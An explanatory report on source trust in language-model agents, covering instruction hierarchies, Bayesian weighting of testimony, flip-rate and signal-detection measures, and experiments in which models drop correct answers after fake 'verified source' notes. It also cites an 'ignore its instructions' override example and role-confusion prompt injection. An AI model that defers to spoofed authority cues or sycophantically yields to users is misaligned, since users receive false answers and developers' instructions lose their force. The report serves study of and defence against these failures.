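# Source trust and evidence quality in language-model agents: how they decide what to believe when a user, reviewer, tool or other agent disagrees

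## How claims reach an agent and who makes them

A large language model is a program that continues text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, so that some of what it writes becomes actions, such as searching the web, editing a file, sending an email or giving part of its task to another agent. An agent regularly receives statements that contradict its conclusions. For example, a user may object to its answer, a test may fail, a web page may give a different date, or a second agent's report may conflict with an earlier one. The agent must then decide how much to trust the source of the statement and how much weight to give the reasons that came with it.

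In this report, an agent "believes" a claim when it states the claim or acts on it, regardless of what happens inside the agent. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting sources, similarly does not assume that models have preferences of their own, since they may be reproducing human habits of trusting some sources over others that left traces in the training data.

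### One context, many speakers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the loop. The model's input is a conversation, which is a list of messages. An early message lists the available tools and the syntax for calling them. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. A program runs the tool and appends the result to the list as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer list. This repeats until the model marks a message as the end of its turn. Engineers call the text the model receives its context. Everything an agent knows about its task comes from this context or from the model's training.

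Suppose a coding agent is halfway through looking for a bug. Its context holds a system prompt (standing instructions at the top, which the user often cannot see), the user's description of the fault, several source files, some documentation it retrieved, and its own earlier messages, including one in which it concluded that the bug is in file A. Three more messages then arrive. The user writes that the bug is in file B. A reviewer agent, a second model that checks the first one's work, comments that file A is fine. The log of a test run lists a failure at a line in file A. The agent's earlier conclusion and the test log now suggest the bug is in file A, while the user and the reviewer disagree. All four statements reached the agent in the same form, as text in a single list.

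To keep the speakers apart, the application attaches a role to each message. OpenAI's scheme has five:

| Role | Who writes the message | What it might hold in the bug case |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Rules for the product in which the agent runs |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | An instruction to run the tests before changing a file |
| User | The end user, or a developer passing in data | The claim that the bug is in file B |
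| Assistant | Normally the model itself | The earlier conclusion that the bug is in file A |
| Tool | A program | The test log |

A message's role does not reliably identify who wrote it, because the developer chooses which role the application assigns. The "user" role also serves as a catch-all for data, so a reviewer's comment might arrive as a user message in one product and as a tool result in another. Developers can also insert assistant messages that the model never wrote, so what looks like an agent's own earlier conclusion may have come from someone else. OpenAI notes that in an application built on its API, the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

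The model also receives roles as text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the whole input as one continuous stream that special markers divide into roles. Each marker is meant to signal how the model should treat the text that follows. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Assistant text is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Tool text is material the model should use but never obey. The model learns these meanings imperfectly in training. Ye and colleagues found that models infer a passage's role more from how it sounds than from the marker around it.

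A source cue is any sign in the text of who is making a claim, such as a name, a job title, the word "verified", the brand of a model or the message role. The provider controls the role markers, but anyone whose words end up in the context can write the other cues.

The messenger may also have observed nothing. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) defines a source as an original observer, an evidence record as an observation produced by a source, and a relay as a messenger that faithfully passes on a record without adding a new observation. In the bug case, the test run is a source and its log is a record. If the reviewer ran the program itself before commenting, it is a second source. If it only read somebody's note about file A and repeated the verdict, it is a relay, and its comment adds no evidence. The comment may be worded identically in both cases.

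### Authority to instruct and authority to be believed

According to *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a person who asserts something typically claims enough epistemic authority for the listener to believe it, while a person who requests something claims enough practical or moral authority for the listener to comply. For agents, the same distinction separates authority to instruct, the standing to tell an agent what to do, from authority to be believed, the standing to have one's factual claims accepted because of who one is.

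Developers have worked out the first kind in detail. They usually use an instruction hierarchy, which ranks message roles to determine which instruction the model follows when two conflict. A simple version ranks system messages first, followed by developer, user and tool messages. OpenAI puts a set of fixed rules above all of these and gives no authority to tool messages or the assistant's own messages. The model is meant to collect every candidate instruction, then drop any that conflicts with a higher-ranked one or that a later message at the same level replaces. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up a maths tutor to give hints but never full solutions. When a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints.

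The ordering works just as well for the coding agent, as long as the dispute is about what to do. If the developer has forbidden changes to a folder and the user asks for an edit inside it, the agent follows the developer. If a line in the test log reads "delete this test", the agent treats it as information about the log, because the log has no authority to give instructions.

The same ordering is a poor way to settle the factual question. It ranks the user above the tool, so the agent would have to conclude that the bug is in file B, even though the user may be guessing and the log comes from a program that ran the code. The agent ran the test to find out something that neither it nor the user knew, and the test would be pointless if the user's guess always overrode the result. Even a developer message, at the top of the ordering, may state that the project uses version 2 of a library when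 the list of installed packages shows version 3. That mistake doesn't affect the developer's right to say which files the agent may touch.

The instruction hierarchy cannot settle a conflict between claims, because it applies only to instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) formally defines the hierarchy, ranking system above user, user above conversation history, and history above tool. It splits each message into an instruction part, which calls for some behaviour, and a data part, which the model processes without acting on it. The split depends on context. An email that asks for a product's release date is only data when the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it contains an instruction when the user wants replies sent. An instruction is in force unless it conflicts with one of higher privilege. This rule does not apply to data parts, so contradictory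 claims such as "The bug is in B" and "failure in A" both remain in the context.

Adding more levels to the instruction hierarchy does not change this. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) objects to the usual ordering because it relies on a few role labels fixed in training, while agents process text from a wide range of sources. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists some of these sources, such as sub-agents, company databases, live data services and sensors. It also reports results from a test with up to twelve levels of conflicting instructions across 853 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten models, reached 42.7% accuracy, and GPT-5.4 reached 39.5% despite scoring above 99% on ordinary two-level tests. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect score would mean only that a model always knows whose instruction to follow, which would not settle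 where the bug is.

A second fixed ordering, for deciding what to believe, does not look promising either. *Whose Facts Win?* takes the position that trust in institutions is generally good, but argues that there is no perfect, context-free ranking of sources to which developers could align models. Lobbies can capture an institution, and on some matters a marginalised individual is more credible than the official view. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of instruction hierarchies, also avoids prescribing one trust ordering for every application that uses tools. In its example, a system may require the agent to obey an authenticated permission checker before carrying out a user's request. The checker's decision then binds the agent because someone higher up delegated that authority. A document in a tool result does not gain the same authority just because it contains the words of an authoritative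 decision.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, also distinguish their research from instruction-hierarchy training, which addresses which instructions to follow. They study how attributing a claim to a source affects whether a model accepts it. In their example, an agent correctly states a museum's closing time, then runs a web search, finds a page that lists a different time as "verified", and changes its answer. The agent accepted a false statement because of a source cue. The search tool had worked, and nobody had given the agent an instruction it should have refused. Deference is adopting a claim because of its source rather than the reasons for it, and sycophancy is deference to the user.

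The two kinds of authority overlap when an instruction rests on a factual claim. "Fix the bug in file B" is an order, but it also presupposes that B contains the bug. OpenAI says that an instruction no longer counts as applicable if the model suspects it is mistaken, and that the model should lean towards asking before it takes a consequential step if the user may have made a mistake. The user can therefore decide that the agent will work on file B, but that decision gives the agent no reason to report that B was at fault. A good agent would mention the log before it starts.

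### Vigilance towards the speaker and towards the content

People face the same problem whenever they learn something by being told. Sperber and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and philosophers, argue that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, that guard against the risk of being misinformed. In their account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust and does not mean suspicion. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement, for example, walk close to strangers without fear, partly because everyone pays some attention to where others are walking.

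One of the two targets of vigilance is the speaker, who must be competent (have genuine information) and benevolent (be willing to share it). Both vary with the topic and the occasion. For example, Joan may be reliable on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. In the bug case, the user may know the program's history better than anyone but not have looked at today's failure. A test log has no intentions, so benevolence is a poor criterion for it. Its reliability depends on whether the test works and whether it ran on the current version of the code.

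The other target is the content. Some statements, such as a logical proof, deserve belief whoever makes them, and others, such as a contradiction, deserve none. Most fall in between, and the listener has to check how well they fit with what he or she already believes. A speaker can also offer an argument, and then, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, the listener is supposed to be persuaded by the premises rather than by trust in the speaker. Evidence quality is how strongly the reasons or data bear on the claim, whoever offers them.

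Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people are vigilant by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert showed participants statements about invented or unfamiliar words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted participants during the signal, they later tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that people accept a statement first and doubt it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the falsehood of such a sentence has no consequences for anyone. When other researchers repeated the design with statements whose falsehood mattered, for instance that Patrick is a good father, automatic acceptance disappeared. The view that people accept claims by default also faces another difficulty, because a listener who examines claims only when circumstances call for it must notice those circumstances, and that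 already takes vigilance.

Sperber and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a claim contradicts an existing belief. If the speaker is unreliable, the listener can reject the claim. If the speaker has authority on the point and the belief is weak, the listener can correct the belief. For example, if you thought Gil was in his early twenties and he tells you that he is 29, you accept that. The third situation is hard because both the speaker and the belief seem reliable. If Lucy tells you that Gil must be in his early thirties, you have to revise either your estimate of his age or your confidence in her. The coding agent is in this third situation because a plausible user disputes a conclusion that the log supports.

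*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. Anyone can claim to be an expert, so a claim of expertise that the agent cannot verify should count for little when the speaker has no record of reliability. The paper sorts the grounds given for a claim by whether the agent can check them. "It's in B, I'm a senior engineer" gives no grounds. "The vendor's bulletin says it's in B" gives grounds that the agent cannot check if it has no access to the bulletin. "Call the function in B with an empty list and look at what it returns" gives a test that the agent can run, whether the advice came from the user, the reviewer or a web page.

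### Two opposite errors

Suppose the bug is in file A. The user insists it is in B, the reviewer finds no fault in A, and the agent abandons its correct conclusion and rewrites B, which had no bug. A change of answer after a challenge is a flip, and this one is harmful because the first answer was right.

Suppose instead that the bug is in file B. The log correctly showed the program failing at a line in A, but it failed there only because B had passed it a bad value. The user was right, and so, in a sense, was the reviewer. An agent that points to the log and keeps patching A has rejected a true correction, when changing its answer would have been useful. Until somebody traces the bad value, the agent's context can be identical in both cases, so a further check is more useful than either holding firm or politely giving in.

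Basta and colleagues point out that an agent that concedes to every challenge can be led into wrong answers and actions that break its policies, but one that never concedes can't be corrected. Their second experiment examines the same two errors in actions instead of answers. A customer-support agent may change an account only for a verified user, so it can err by making the change for an unverified user or by refusing a verified one. Counting only how often an agent abandons correct answers misses its failures to accept valid corrections, so an agent that resists all pressure looks the same as one that resists only unjustified pressure.

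## How much a source should count and how this is measured

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for deciding when an agent should give way and when it should hold firm. It is a theorem of probability that gives how far new evidence should move a belief. It combines the agent's confidence before the challenge with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the agent's confidence. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat this ratio as the measure of how informative evidence is.

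### A source of known accuracy

Suppose there are only two possibilities, A and B, and the agent is 80% sure of A. Its odds are 4 to 1. A source then says B. If the source is right 70% of the time, it says B in 70% of the cases where B is true and in 30% of the cases where A is true. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

new odds of A to B = old odds × (chance of hearing "B" if A is true ÷ chance of hearing "B" if B is true)

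This gives odds of 4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.71, so the agent should still be 63% sure of A. It should keep its answer and state it with less confidence. If the source is right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 0.44 and the agent should switch to B.

| What the agent hears | Odds of A to B | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00 | 80% |
| "B" from a source that is right 70% of the time | 1.71 | 63% |
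| "B" from a source that is right 90% of the time | 0.44 | 31% |
| "B" from two independent 70% sources | 0.73 | 42% |
| "B" from a 70% source, repeated by a second | 1.71 | 63% |
| "B" from a 70% source and a second that copies it half the time | 1.31 | 57% |
| "B" from one 70% source and "A" from another, independent one | 4.00 | 80% |

Two 70% sources are enough to change the answer only if their errors are independent, meaning that, whatever the truth is, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. A source that merely repeats the first report adds no evidence, and one that partly copies it adds less than an independent source would. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, derive the general formula for any number of reports on each side. They assume independence, two hypotheses and sources of identical quality, and acknowledge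 that this may look too idealised.

Their formula also allows a source to make the two kinds of mistake at different rates, which suits a user who speaks up only when something looks wrong. If such a user objects to half of the agent's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 5, and an agent that was 80% sure of its answer should drop to 44%. Under the formula, no number of contrary reports can lower a starting confidence of exactly 100%.

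### Learning how reliable a source is

The 70% figure could come from calibration, one of the strategies Bovens and Hartmann consider in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* for instruments that are less than fully reliable. Calibrating a reviewer agent would mean giving it code with known bugs and counting how many it finds. An agent in the middle of a task rarely has such a record, so it may have to judge the source and the claim together.

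Haenni and Hartmann describe a simple model in which a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. In this example, an agent is 80% sure that A is true rather than B, and gives a source a 40% chance of being reliable. If an unreliable source is equally likely to say A or B, the source is right 70% of the time, and hearing it say B lowers the agent's confidence in A to 63%. Because B seemed unlikely, the report also lowers the chance that the source is reliable, from 40% to 21%. If a second, independent source of the same kind also says B, the chance that the first source is reliable rises back to 33%.

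McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, similarly finds that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" credibility they lost by making an improbable claim. She adds that a witness who reports the winning number of a fair lottery loses no credibility to begin with, even though any particular number was very unlikely, because the improbability comes only from how specific the report is.

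An agent that judges sources by whether they agree with it can make its own errors harder to correct. If it is 95% sure of A, one contradiction from the same source would lower its estimate of the chance that the source is reliable from 40% to 6%. If the agent is wrong about A, it has discounted a source that was right, and it will give that source's next correction less weight too.

Agreement on something specific can be strong evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which agreement among several independent witnesses makes an initially less plausible report more credible than an initially more plausible one. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in either of two files, and two sources of the kind described above name the same file. The agent should be 84% sure that the bug is in that file. If there are instead a hundred files,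 and unreliable sources pick one at random, each file starts with a 1% chance of containing the bug. But if both sources name file 57, the agent should be 98% sure that the bug is there, because two random picks would rarely match. The argument fails if unreliable sources tend to blame the same file, such as the most recently edited one.

Two different sources are not always stronger evidence than one source consulted twice. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) show this with the same type of model in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*. Suppose each testing tool has a 30% chance of being reliable. If a broken tool reports a failure at random half the time, two failures from separate tools have a likelihood ratio of 3.4, against 2.7 for two from the same tool. If a broken tool reports a failure only one time in ten, the ratios are 28 for separate tools and 44 for the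 same tool. A broken tool would then rarely report two failures in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the tool works. This holds only if a broken tool produces a fresh random result on every run, because a tool with a fixed fault would repeat its mistake.

### When reasons make the speaker matter less

A source often gives reasons as well as a verdict, and the agent then has to combine the strength of those reasons with the reliability of the source. Hahn and colleagues show that the two multiply. The probability of hearing a report is the average of the probabilities that a reliable source and an unreliable source would give it, weighted by how likely the source is to be of each kind. Doubts about the source therefore weaken strong evidence more than weak evidence.

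Doubt about a source also limits how sure its evidence can make a listener. A listener who starts at 50% should become 99% sure after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, if the source is fully reliable. If the source has only a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise reports at random, the same evidence should make the listener 79% sure. Even overwhelming evidence from this source could not take the listener past 80%, because the report might still be random.

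Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. In the first experiment, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues, including one in which Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe. Dave cites either one experiment or fifty that found no side effects, and he read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from a "wowee.com" address. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. More experiments and a better source both raised the ratings, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

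The second experiment measured how much 120 undergraduates changed their belief that an energy drink works. A moderately strong argument based on athletes' endorsements moved them more when it came from a consumer watchdog than when it came from a spam email. The source made no significant difference when the argument was strong and cited test results, or when it was very weak and about bubbles. These results fit the general pattern the theory predicts, but do not show that people give sources the right weight. Hahn and colleagues note that their rating scale was too coarse to calculate individual likelihood ratios.

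Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that the speaker's standing adds almost nothing once the argument is good enough. He compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent. If each makes a claim about rocks without supporting it, the listener reasonably believes the geologist. If both then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist has at most a minor advantage.

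A claim's truth tends to produce good arguments for it, and those arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, which is useful to a listener who hasn't seen them. Once the listener has the argument, the expert's belief adds no further evidence. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. The chance that the pavement is slippery is 9% if we know only that it is night, and 90% if we know that the sprinkler is on. Somebody who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from hearing that it is night.

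The apparent disagreement with Hahn and colleagues, for whom the source always matters, comes from a difference in what the listener can see. Jimmy never sees the fifty experiments. He has Dave's word that a publication reported them, so he depends on both Dave and the publication. A coding agent that can run the test a user suggests sees the result for itself, and the user's job title has no bearing on that result. If the user cites a bulletin that the agent cannot open, the agent is in Jimmy's position, and the user's record is most of the evidence it has.

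Many arguments can be only partly checked. Yudkowsky's account applies only when the listener can follow the technical steps, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". He also accepts that authority always counts a little, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument omits, and because some steps rest on judgement that takes decades to acquire. An agent that has confirmed every fact in a user's argument may still have reason to ask what the user left out.

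### Whether an unverified claim of expertise should count

Basta and colleagues give no weight to a bare credential such as "I'm a senior engineer". In their formal definition, a vigilant agent is equally ready to concede, and equally good at telling right challenges from wrong ones, whether the user merely disagrees or claims expertise, however strong the claim. They argue that anyone can make such a claim freely, so it carries little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's.

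Even if an unverified job title is weak evidence, it should still change an agent's confidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose real senior engineers are right in 90% of disputes and everyone else in 50%. If half of the people who call themselves senior engineers are telling the truth, people who claim the title are right 70% of the time, and an agent that was 80% sure of its answer should drop to 63% when one of them disagrees. If only one in ten is telling the truth, the agent should drop only to 77%.

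In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) test language models on the expectation that they should be more confident in evidence attributed to a reputable, authoritative source than in evidence attributed to an anonymous online post or an individual. Another language model wrote these passages, so the attributions were only text. An agent that gave no weight to attributions it couldn't verify would fail this part of their test.

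How much weight a claimed job title should get depends on who is likely to be claiming it, and that can change. Once people know that agents yield to job titles, those who want something from an agent have a reason to invent one, and the share of honest claims falls. In a public support chat where a title could unlock somebody's account, it is safer to give the title no weight. In a small team where nobody gains by pretending, ignoring the title discards some information. In both settings, a claim of expertise is a better reason to recheck the answer than to change it, especially when rechecking takes little effort.

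### Flip rate and weight of advice

The most direct test of whether an agent follows Bayes' rule is to measure its confidence before and after it sees evidence. Kim and colleagues did this with 2024 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Accurate supporting passages raised confidence, as they should. Passages from an unrelated question should not have changed it, but GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence on a set of science questions fell from 85% to 71%. The results also depended on how they measured confidence. Misleading passages significantly lowered only GPT-4o's confidence, and only when they asked it to state a number. Confidence estimated from the probabilities of its output words, or from repeated answers, did not fall significantly.

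Most studies use a simpler measure, the flip rate, which is the share of challenges after which the agent changes its answer. It is easy to understand, but it mixes harmful flips with useful ones. An agent that flips on 40% of challenges might be accepting mostly good corrections or mostly bad ones.

A flip rate can also include changes that the challenge didn't cause, since models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Basta and colleagues therefore ask each question several times and keep only those on which the agent's answers agree. For comparison, they also test a neutral request to double-check the answer. If 12% of answers change after a user objects and 8% change after the neutral request, the objection accounts for only about four percentage points. They also record concessions separately from hedges, refusals and moves to a third answer, whereas a plain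 count of changed answers would combine them.

Numerical estimates allow a finer measure. In judge–advisor research, a branch of psychology, one participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is how far the judge moved as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

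If an agent first estimates that a job will take 40 days, is told 60 and settles on 45, it has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the agent ignored the advice, and 1 means it adopted the advice entirely. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) adapt this measure to conversations with several disagreeing sources.

A weight of 0.25 could be too high or too low, depending on the advisor. If both estimates are free of systematic bias and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.8 when the agent's typical error is twice the advisor's. Averaging weights obscures how an agent uses advice, since a mean of 0.5 can come from an agent that always splits the difference or from one that ignores the advice half the time and adopts it fully the other half. The measure also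 becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate; for example, an agent that moves from 40 to 42 after receiving advice of 41 scores 2.

### Discrimination and readiness to concede

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, gives separate measures of how well an agent tells correct challenges from incorrect ones and how readily it concedes. The experimenter must challenge the agent both when its answer is wrong and when it is right. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct challenges to which the agent concedes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect challenges to which it concedes.

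The theory treats each challenge as producing some degree of conviction that the challenger is right. Conviction varies from case to case along a bell curve, and the curve for correct challenges sits higher than the curve for incorrect ones. The agent concedes whenever its conviction passes a threshold. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Readiness to concede, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, with negative values for an agent that gives way easily. Basta and colleagues, who apply both measures to seven models, calculate them as follows:

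d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.3) is −0.52. Two invented agents show why the separation matters:

| | Concedes when challenger is right (H) | Concedes when challenger is wrong (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

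Agent 1 abandons three times as many correct answers as the other agent, mostly because its threshold for conceding is lower. The two agents distinguish correct from incorrect challenges almost equally well, but counting only harmful flips would make Agent 1 look much worse. An agent that conceded to 80% of both correct and incorrect challenges would have a d' of 0, since its concessions would not depend on who was right.

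Neither number is enough to choose between the two agents, because the better choice depends on how often challengers are right. If one challenge in five is correct, Agent 1 ends up with the right answer 72% of the time and Agent 2 with 82%. An agent that ignored every challenge would be right 80% of the time, which is better than Agent 1. When more than 40% of challenges are correct, Agent 1 is right more often than Agent 2. A c of zero is therefore not always best. If one challenge in five is correct and both kinds of error are equally bad, an agent with Agent 2's discrimination should set c at about 1.08, which would make it even harder to persuade than Agent 2 is now.

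The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same spread. If they don't, a change in the agent's threshold alone can make it appear to discriminate better or worse. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so the analyst has to adjust the counts, and in a small test this adjustment can affect the result a lot.

Correct challenges concern questions the agent got wrong, while incorrect challenges concern questions it got right. The questions it got wrong are probably harder, and the agent may have been less sure of those answers from the start. It could therefore concede more often on them without recognising that the correction is valid. For this reason, Basta and colleagues treat d' as a measure of behaviour on the chosen questions, not as direct evidence that an agent recognises a valid correction. A high d' also doesn't show whether the agent responded to the speaker or to the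 reasons. Testing that requires an experiment that changes only the source cue and keeps the claim and its evidence fixed.

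## What changes when the same claim is given a different source

Kumar and Chopra tested this with trivia questions. Each question came with two possible answers, and the model had to reply in one short sentence. The neutral prompt contained only the question. The correct-source prompt added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the right answer. The wrong-source prompt used the same note with the wrong answer. For the questions a model answered correctly with the neutral prompt, Kumar and Chopra counted how often it switched to the wrong answer with the wrong-source prompt. Qwen3.5, for example, wrote that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus with the neutral prompt, but a moon of Saturn with the wrong-source prompt.

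| Model | Wrong answers with no note | Correct answers that flipped after the wrong-source note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Seven of the eight models gave up between 45% and 88% of their correct answers, and Gemini-3.1-Pro gave up almost none. Kumar and Chopra regard Gemini as a real exception because the same prompt changed every other model's answers, but they don't explain why it differs. Their scoring program could also read only 77% of Gemini's replies. With no note, OLMo-3.1 was wrong on 53% of questions, about as often as random guessing (50%). Many of its "correct" answers were therefore probably guesses, which makes its figure less informative.

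All of these flips are harmful, so the results cannot show whether a source cue affects a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones or only its readiness to concede. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tests endorsements of both right and wrong answers by people of different stated expertise. Endorsements from people with more expertise moved the models more, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the others. Models also became more confident in the errors that highly expert endorsers led them into. The models seem to concede more readily to experts, with no sign that they became better at telling good endorsements from bad ones.

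### Stronger wording and different speakers

A note might change a model's answer merely by mentioning another option. To check this, Kumar and Chopra kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and varied the note's wording, from "One source suggests the answer might be X" through "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X" to the verified source. In all five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the hedged wording caused the fewest switches to the wrong answer and the verified source the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after the hedged wording, 21% after the assertive one and 67% after the verified source. The wordings differ in certainty as well as source, since "might be" is weaker than "is". But the jump from 21% to 67% is hard to explain by certainty alone, because "strongly suggested" already sounds fairly sure.

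The second comparison replaced the source with a user who wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is X". Compared with no note, the verified source raised GPT-OSS's rate of wrong answers by 79 percentage points, and the user raised it by 21. The changes were 80 and 1 points for Grok-4.20, and 35 and −3 for GPT-5.4. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 would therefore have passed a test of sycophancy, although both deferred heavily to the verified source.

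Besides having different speakers, the two prompts put the statement in different places, and only one included the hedge "pretty sure". In a stricter version, the prompt first identified the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same sentence in both cases. The models still agreed with the wrong answer more often when it came from the expert source, by 20 points in Qwen3.5, 34 in OLMo-3.1 and 50 in GPT-OSS. These gaps are 42% smaller than with the looser wording, a reduction that matches across all three models to within a tenth of a percentage point. Such a close match is unusual for three unrelated models, so an independent replication would be useful.

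Where the note appears also matters. Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 85% of the time when the note was next to the question, 41% when it was in a retrieved document and 27% when it was in the system message. The model may treat a note beside the question partly as a request to answer from it, so some of the measured deference may be compliance with that request rather than belief in the note.

### Source and user directions inside the model

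The behavioural gap between source and user could come from one internal process that a source triggers more strongly, or from two processes. Kumar and Chopra tested this by changing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. Each layer of the model's network produces a long list of these numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a feature of the text.

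They fitted a source direction in three steps:

1. Run many questions through the model in the neutral form and in the wrong-source form, and record the activations at one layer and one position in the text.
2. Average the activations for each form and subtract the neutral average from the wrong-source average.
3. Scale the difference to length 1. The result, v, is the direction in which the note typically moves the activations.

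The user direction comes from the same procedure with the user's claim in place of the note. To remove a direction, the experimenter intervenes while the model processes a new prompt and replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The term h · v measures how far the activations extend along v, and α sets how much of that component to remove. For example, if h were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), removing the component with α = 1 would leave (0, 4), because everything at right angles to v stays the same. If the model then stops repeating the wrong answer, the component along v was helping to cause that behaviour.

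The next table gives the change in wrong answers, in percentage points, after removal with α = 1.

| Model | Source direction removed: source prompts | Source direction removed: user prompts | User direction removed: source prompts | User direction removed: user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |

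In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing either direction mainly affected the prompts that direction was fitted on, which would be surprising if a single process handled deference to both the user and the source. The separation was only partial in OLMo-3.1. Removing its user direction left deference to the source unchanged, but removing its source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did.

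The source and user directions are also nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99 (1 would mean identical directions). Kumar and Chopra suggest that both consist mostly of a shared component, which represents the fact that somebody has endorsed an answer, plus a small component specific to the speaker. They present this as an interpretation because they did not isolate the shared component. Consistent with this interpretation, a more general "authority" direction, fitted on correct and wrong source notes together, also made GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 give in more often to a user who kept repeating a false premise.

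Removing a whole direction might disturb more than the model's representation of the speaker. For a narrower test, Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations over the words of the cue, took the difference between source and user prompts, and subtracted what the two had in common. They then added this difference to the activations without changing the prompt. Pushing a source prompt towards "user" closed 55% to 61% of the gap in deference between the two speakers, and pushing a user prompt towards "source" increased agreement. This held in all three models, on 512 questions not used in the fitting.

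Two models did not fit the pattern. In OLMo-2, removing the source direction cut deference to the source by 66 points, but removing a control direction that represents the model's ordinary assistant persona cut it by 70. The experiment therefore does not show that the effect came from the source. Gemma-4 followed the verified source in 63% of cases, and its fitted authority direction tracked how strongly the note was worded, yet removing that direction lowered its wrong answers only from 59% to 56%. A single direction at one layer does not seem to control deference in Gemma-4.

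Removing the authority direction worked better in other models, lowering wrong answers on source prompts from 43% to 5% in Qwen3.5, from 83% to 53% in OLMo-2, from 83% to 64% in OLMo-3.1 and from 60% to 44% in GPT-OSS. Some of these recoveries are doubtful, because the scoring program accepted replies that stated the wrong answer in a full sentence and then appended the right one. To see whether the intervention damaged the models, Kumar and Chopra gave each one 300 academic questions from MMLU-Pro and 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They detected no loss of accuracy, but with so few questions they could have missed a loss of 6 to 14 points. They did not test whether the altered models still accepted a correct source, so a model that ignored every source would have passed all of these checks.

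### Experts, friends and other models

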